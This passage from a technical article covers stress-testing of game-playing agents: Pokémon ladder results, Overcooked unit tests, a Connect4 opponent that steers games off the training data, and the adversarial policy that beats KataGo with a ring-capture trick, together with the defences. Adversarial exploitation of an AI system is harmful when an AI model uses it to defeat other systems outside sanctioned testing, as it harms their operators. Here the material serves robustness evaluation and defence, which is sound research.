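In its two ladder runs with the 16 teams, the agent mostly stayed between 1350 and 1400 Elo, and its GXE was 72–74%.

The agent's match win rates, 75% with users' teams and 58% with house teams, aren't directly comparable because the match lengths differed. The totals show that every house-team match lasted one game, while nearly all the matches with users' teams were best of three. A longer match favours the stronger player. Someone who wins 65% of individual games should win about 72% of best-of-three matches. When individual games are counted instead of matches, the gap shrinks to 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10.

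The results therefore show no sign that users' teams hurt the agent, but they can't rule out a drop of around 10 points. Five of the 12 user-supplied teams had the same six species as a team from self-play, so only seven were new, even if one different species is enough to make a team new. One user played 72 games, almost all with teams they had supplied, and these make up more than half of the games in that row. The agent won 27 of the first 36 games against this user and 21 of the last 36. The user may have learned to beat it, but a difference of this size could also be chance.

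Yu also checked whether an opponent could exploit the agent if shown the probability of each of the agent's actions and which Pokémon the agent had in reserve. This opponent won 52% of games when the agent played as it did on the ladder, and 78% when the agent always chose its most likely action. The 52% isn't directly comparable with the nearly 100% that exploiters won in VGC-Bench. Yu's opponent judged positions using the agent's own calculations, so it couldn't find a strategy that those calculations undervalue. The VGC-Bench exploiters could find such strategies because they learned from the results of real games.

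The ladder runs also show that a team's results among agents may be a poor predictor of its results against people. The teams that did best when the agent played copies of itself gave it no advantage on the ladder. One team that had won a recent major tournament finished last among 32 when the agent played both sides, winning 25% of its games. Yu explains that the team relies on surprising human opponents, which doesn't work against the agent.

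### Metamon's sample teams and teams from recent replays

Metamon has a similar problem with its test teams. Its "competitive" set has fewer than 30 teams per generation, mostly samples that experts designed for beginners. UT-Austin-RPL write that these were once the main teams for testing and deployment and that Metamon "has overfit to them", meaning that the agents play these teams better than their general skill would suggest.

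The developers also test with a second set, called Modern Replays, built from teams in recent human games. The table compares the agents' private-server GXE in percent, first with sample teams and then with teams from replays:

| Agent | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakuna | 75 → 68 | 66 → 71 | 63 → 67 | 60 → 69 |
| Alakazam | 66 → 64 | 59 → 58 | 56 → 61 | 57 → 58 |
| SynRL-V2 | 50 → 54 | 59 → 61 | 55 → 55 | 55 → 56 |
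| Replay-only policy, 200 million parameters | 25 → 30 | 35 → 39 | 39 → 41 | 39 → 44 |

This GXE measures Kakuna only relative to the other agents on the server, so it doesn't show that Kakuna has overfit to the sample teams in generation 1 or that it plays better with unfamiliar teams in the other three. When Kakuna changes teams, so do all its opponents, and most of them come from the same project and may have overfit to the same samples.

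Suppose agent A beats some outside opponent in 60% of games with sample teams and agent B beats it in 50%. With recent teams, these rates drop to 45% and 35%. Under the Bradley–Terry model from the section on checking a log, A should beat B in 60% of games in both cases. A pool containing only A and B would therefore show no change, although both had become much worse. In the real pool, the average generation 1 score of the 15 agents with results for both sets is 51% with sample teams and 52% with recent ones. The average should be near 50% however well or badly the agents play as a group.

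The scores can still show which agents' results fall more with recent teams. In generation 1, Kakuna's lead over the replay-only policy shrinks from 50 points to 38 with these teams, which would be consistent with some overfitting by Kakuna, the later agent. In generation 4, however, the lead grows from 21 points to 25. With recent teams, Alakazam scores below Kadabra4 in all four generations, although UT-Austin-RPL describe it as more robust to diverse teams than its predecessors Kadabra3 and Kadabra4.

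Metamon's published ratings against people don't show how well its agents play with unfamiliar teams, because the rated games used sample teams. Kakuna's 82% rating in generation 1 may overstate how well it would do with a team from a recent replay. UT-Austin-RPL doesn't report a comparable rating for teams from recent replays.

To measure the drop, the developers could have Kakuna play 1,000 games against an outside program such as Foul Play with both sides drawing teams from the sample set, then another 1,000 with both drawing from the recent set. If Kakuna won 70% of the games with sample teams and 60% with recent ones, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 2 points. Weak teams alone couldn't explain the difference, since both players would have them equally often. Foul Play's strength might still change a little, because its usage statistics may fit one set better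 than the other. Repeating the comparison with a second outside program would show how much the result depends on the opponent.

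## Overcooked and board games: test episodes written by hand, steered off the data or found by search

The tests with new Pokémon teams sample from teams that people might bring, but a policy's worst mistakes may occur in situations that such a sample almost never includes. To look for these mistakes, a tester can use a *constructed test episode*, a game set up to check one assumption the policy may be making. Writing one by hand requires guessing where the policy will fail. Programming an opponent to steer the game away from the data requires only a reliable judge of good and bad moves. An automated search involves even less guesswork, but it takes a huge number of games.

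### Unit tests in Overcooked

In the version of Overcooked that researchers use, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for a shared 20 points. The other player is a partner rather than an opponent, but the training problem is similar. Researchers record people playing together, train a policy to imitate them, and use it as a stand-in for a human while the agent learns by reinforcement learning.

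Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where programmers write *unit tests* that pair an unusual input with the correct output. The researchers looked for unusual kitchen situations in which any person could see what the agent should do. They wrote ten kinds of test in three categories, including these:

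| Category | Situation | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Deliver it |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| Partner | The partner is blocking the dispenser the agent needs | Take the object from a counter |
| Partner, with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |

In a state test, the correct response is the same for every partner. In a partner test, it depends on the partner, and in a memory test the agent has to watch the partner for a while to know which response is correct.

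In one of the partner tests, the partner is carrying a soup and the agent is standing in its way. The partner keeps trying to deliver the soup whatever the agent does, and the agent passes if it moves aside within a time limit. An agent whose training partners usually walked around it might never have learned to move aside. The researchers vary details such as where the two cooks start, because a learned policy can react to differences that shouldn't matter. The score is the share of 50 runs that the agent passes.

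Knott and colleagues checked whether the tests were reasonable by running a planning program they had designed by hand on them. It passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, while no agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The program has almost no memory (it only detects when it is stuck, and then moves at random), so its score on the memory tests suggests that an agent can pass many of them without remembering its partner's behaviour.

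### What the average reward missed

The researchers used the tests to compare three changes to training. One replaced the imitation partner with a planning program that reasons about its partner and makes human-like errors. Another used a population of partners instead of one. The third, *diverse starts*, began practice games from positions that had occurred in human games.

They also measured each agent's *validation reward*, its average score with 20 partner models that it hadn't trained with. Ten of these were imitation models trained on a separate half of the human games, and ten were planning programs with different settings. The two measures often disagreed:

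| Change | Unit tests | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse starts, with imitation partners | Mostly better | About the same |
| Diverse starts, with planning partners | Mostly better | Worse |
| One planning partner instead of one imitation partner | Better on state tests | Nearly identical |
| Ten partners of each type instead of 20 imitation partners | About the same | Clearly better |
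| Many imitation partners instead of one | Better | Better |

The result for mixed partners shows how validation can mislead. The validation partners were the same half-and-half mixture, so the agent probably scored higher because it had practised with similar partners.

Testing an agent on a held-out half of a log can't detect problems with behaviour that is missing from the whole log. For each of their four new kitchens, Knott and colleagues had only 28 to 31 usable human games. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of games has a 73% chance of being absent from 31 games. The researchers had also removed games in which the players seemed disengaged. This makes the data cleaner but may exclude partners who stop playing, in which case an agent can't be trained or tested with such partners using either half of the log.

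Testing with people doesn't fully solve this problem. Knott and colleagues found in early trials that people's play varied so much that learning anything about robustness would have required huge samples.

### Recent tests with human partners

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent without human games. They trained six partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. The agent then practised with all these versions, again in generated kitchens. The researchers paired it and five other agents with 73 people in two kitchens where most of the others had trained but the new agent had not. The new agent still had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable.

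*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that its agent scored higher with real people than agents trained with five earlier methods. The agent practised with simulated partners chosen because it worked badly with them. So in a small game with a shared goal, varied artificial partners can prepare an agent for people it has never met, without a human log that could go out of date.

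But these are still averages. If one person in 100 has a certain habit, there is a 48% chance that none of 73 participants has it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a check closer to a unit test, comparing the agent's choices in the same kitchen position with partners at different stages of training. The agent tended to put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, but preferred a pot where the onion would complete a soup when its partner was weak. Because the position was the same, the difference came from what the agent remembered about its partner, as in the lead-swap test proposed for Metamon.

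Zhang and colleagues and *ROTATE* (2025) both test agents with imitation partners trained on human data that Micah Carroll and colleagues released years earlier. These partners can reveal large failures. In *ROTATE*, three of the competing methods did well in some kitchens, but in at least one of the five, each scored between 25% and 43% of what the imitation partner scored with a copy of itself. However, these partners can't reveal problems with habits that the people in the dataset didn't have.

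### An opponent that leaves the data on purpose

In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) built an opponent that finds unfamiliar positions by itself. They used Connect4, in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns to get four in a row. The game has about four trillion positions, but a program called a solver can calculate the best move in each. With perfect play, the first player always wins.

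The learned policy plays first, so its opponent is in a theoretically lost position from the start. Any move still loses against perfect play, so the opponent can afford to play strangely. It follows this rule:

1. Ask the solver who would win from the current position with perfect play.
2. If the opponent would lose, choose at random among its suboptimal moves, leaving out any that would let the policy win immediately.
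3. As soon as the policy makes a mistake that gives the opponent a winning position, play the solver's best moves until the end.

Step 2 leads the policy away from the games it learned from, and step 3 exploits its first decisive error. The opponent doesn't need a list of the positions the policy plays badly.

The researchers tested two policies. The *imitator* learned from games between perfect players. The *explorer* also learned to imitate perfect moves, but from a wider range of positions, because the researchers had another player seek out unfamiliar positions and recorded the solver's reply in each. The ordinary opponents used the solver's scores with added randomness, and ranged from level 1 (strongest) to level 5 (weakest).

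| Opponent | Imitator's win rate | Explorer's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steering opponent | 0% | 21% |
| Noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

A test against only the weakest opponent would show the imitator winning more than half its games. It never won against the steering opponent, although the first player can always force a win. But it also lost every game to the strongest ordinary opponent, so its 0% doesn't show that steering was more effective. The explorer's results give some evidence that it was, because its win rate was 11 points lower against the steering opponent than against the opponent at noise level 1. The researchers trained each policy only three times, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

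The table also lacks a control in which the opponent plays as in the log. If the imitator loses even then, its problem isn't unfamiliar positions. Results from smaller games make it less likely that the imitator plays badly in familiar positions. On a three-by-three grid where two players race to a goal, imitators fitted their training data perfectly, but an opponent could still exploit some of them.

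Random moves sometimes expose a weakness. But if only one sequence of five moves leads to it, an opponent choosing among seven columns at random will play that sequence about once in 16,800 games. Viano and colleagues saw a similar effect when collecting data. Random exploration worked slightly better than directed exploration on a small grid but had great difficulty in a game where the weakness lay behind a sequence of eight moves.

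Step 3 depends on the solver, and no perfect solver exists for Go or competitive Pokémon. A tester could use a strong program's estimates instead, but the program may misjudge the same positions that the policy does.

### A blind spot in KataGo

The Go program KataGo has a weakness that its own estimates would not have revealed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found it by training an *adversary*, a network that, like the exploiters in VGC-Bench, learned only to beat its target. The weakness comes from a false assumption that millions of games of self-play didn't correct. Outdated human games didn't cause it, because KataGo's main network learned by self-play, unlike its separate network that imitates humans.

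The adversary learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under a scoring rule for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another one against the patched program, and it found a different weakness:

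| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The games with a million or more positions per move were against KataGo without the patch. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 positions per move.

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't save the ring while it still can. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

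Even amateurs beat the adversary, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

Nobody has established why KataGo misjudges the rings. Its developer suggested that convolutional networks, the type KataGo uses, judge whether a group is safe by using local patterns that don't work for large groups. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same misjudgement has little reason to create such positions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

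### Defences against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions containing the rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even though KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a network with this defence when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

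Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others, each time against newly trained adversaries:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

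The adversary that won 91% of its games got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repetition then prevented KataGo from recapturing. Unlike this adversary, the other three used a ring, in new variants that look much alike to a human player.

The defences still helped, because they made successful attacks take more computing to find. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

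A hand-written test loses much of its value once the policy has trained on it. A developer who adds "partner blocks the dispenser" to the training games needs to keep other versions of the test out of training to check whether the policy has learned more than the exact cases it practised.

### How to build a sound test

A useful test starts with a specific assumption that might be false, such as "a partner in the agent's way will move" or "a large ring of stones is safe". If an agent fails in a kitchen that is unusual but doesn't test such an assumption, its developer learns little about what to fix.

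The test should change only one thing. To study the blind spot, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity in two positions that differ by a single stone, so that only one contains a complete ring. If the tester also changed the size of the group or the score, any of these changes could explain a difference in the result.

A test that changes the game should also include the unchanged game as a control. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes an Overcooked experiment in which the partner acts with varying amounts of noise, and divides each score by the score without noise. This ratio measures how much of its performance an agent keeps, but not how well it plays. Suppose noise lowers one agent's score from 200 to 150 and another's from 100 to 90. The second agent keeps 90% of its score and the first only 75%,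 but the first is still the better partner. A tester should report both scores as well as the ratio.

The episode must also be legal, and a good player must be able to succeed in it. Knott and colleagues point out that a hostile Overcooked partner could simply stand at the delivery point, where it would prevent any agent from scoring. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid rewarding such sabotage by searching for partners with high *regret*:

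$$\text{Regret}(p,c)=V(p,p)-V(p,c)$$

Here $V(p,p)$ is the score of partner $p$ with a copy of itself, and $V(p,c)$ is its score with the agent $c$. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent has something to learn. A partner that always blocks deliveries has zero regret because it scores zero with everyone.

Regret alone isn't enough, because a partner could learn a secret signal, cooperate with copies of itself that give the signal and sabotage everyone else. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore choose partners from a fixed model trained only on cooperative play. Kang, Lee and colleagues (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026) create varied partners by penalizing them for entering certain states. They gradually stop choosing states for the penalty that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. The simplest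 way to check that a hand-written test can be completed is to have a person or a planning program complete it.

Finally, the tester should report how often the situation occurs, both in the log and in current games. If it is common now but missing from the log, the log is probably out of date. If it is rare in both, a newer log won't help much. Even if the situation appears in none of 1,000 independent current games, it could still occur in up to about 0.3% of games, at 95% confidence.

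### Are these situations too rare to matter?

Suppose a situation arises in 0.5% of current games, and the policy wins 10% of those games instead of its usual 60%. Fixing the problem completely would raise the overall win rate by only 0.25 percentage points. The fix might also make the policy worse elsewhere, just as diverse starts lowered the validation reward of agents with planning partners. A developer could therefore reasonably leave the problem alone.

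But the 0.5% applies to opponents who aren't looking for the weakness. If 10% of opponents learn about it and can create the situation in 80% of their games, it will arise in at least 8% of all games. The policy then loses about 4 percentage points, 16 times as much as before, although its weights haven't changed.

Viano and colleagues use a ratio to describe this danger. In simplified form, it is

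$$C=\max_s\frac{d_{\text{exploit}}(s)}{d_{\text{log}}(s)}$$

where $d_{\text{log}}(s)$ is how often position $s$ occurs in the log and $d_{\text{exploit}}(s)$ is how often it occurs when an opponent plays to exploit a learned policy. If a position occurs in one logged game in 1,000 but an exploiting opponent can reach it in half of all games, the ratio is at least 500. If the position never occurs in the log, the ratio is infinite. The frequency in the log can therefore be a very poor guide to the risk.

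A rare situation can quickly become important, as happened with KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the rings before. In a count of ordinary games from those years, the problem would probably have looked negligible. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, but once its games were public, other people used the same method to beat several top Go programs.

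The objection is stronger in Overcooked, because partners share the agent's score and have no reason to seek out its weaknesses. How often a failure occurs in current play is therefore a reasonable guide, although a failure that occurs once in 10,000 games would still happen about 100 times in a million games.

Competitive Pokémon is closer to Go. Opponents want to win, and anyone can download Metamon's public agents and practise against them in private. The strongest policies in the original paper had trouble with long stalls, a weakness opponents could target. On an anonymous ladder, however, opponents first have to recognize the agent, and they can't always force the situation they want. A tester can measure how exploitable the weakness is by telling a few good players about it and counting how often they manage to use it.
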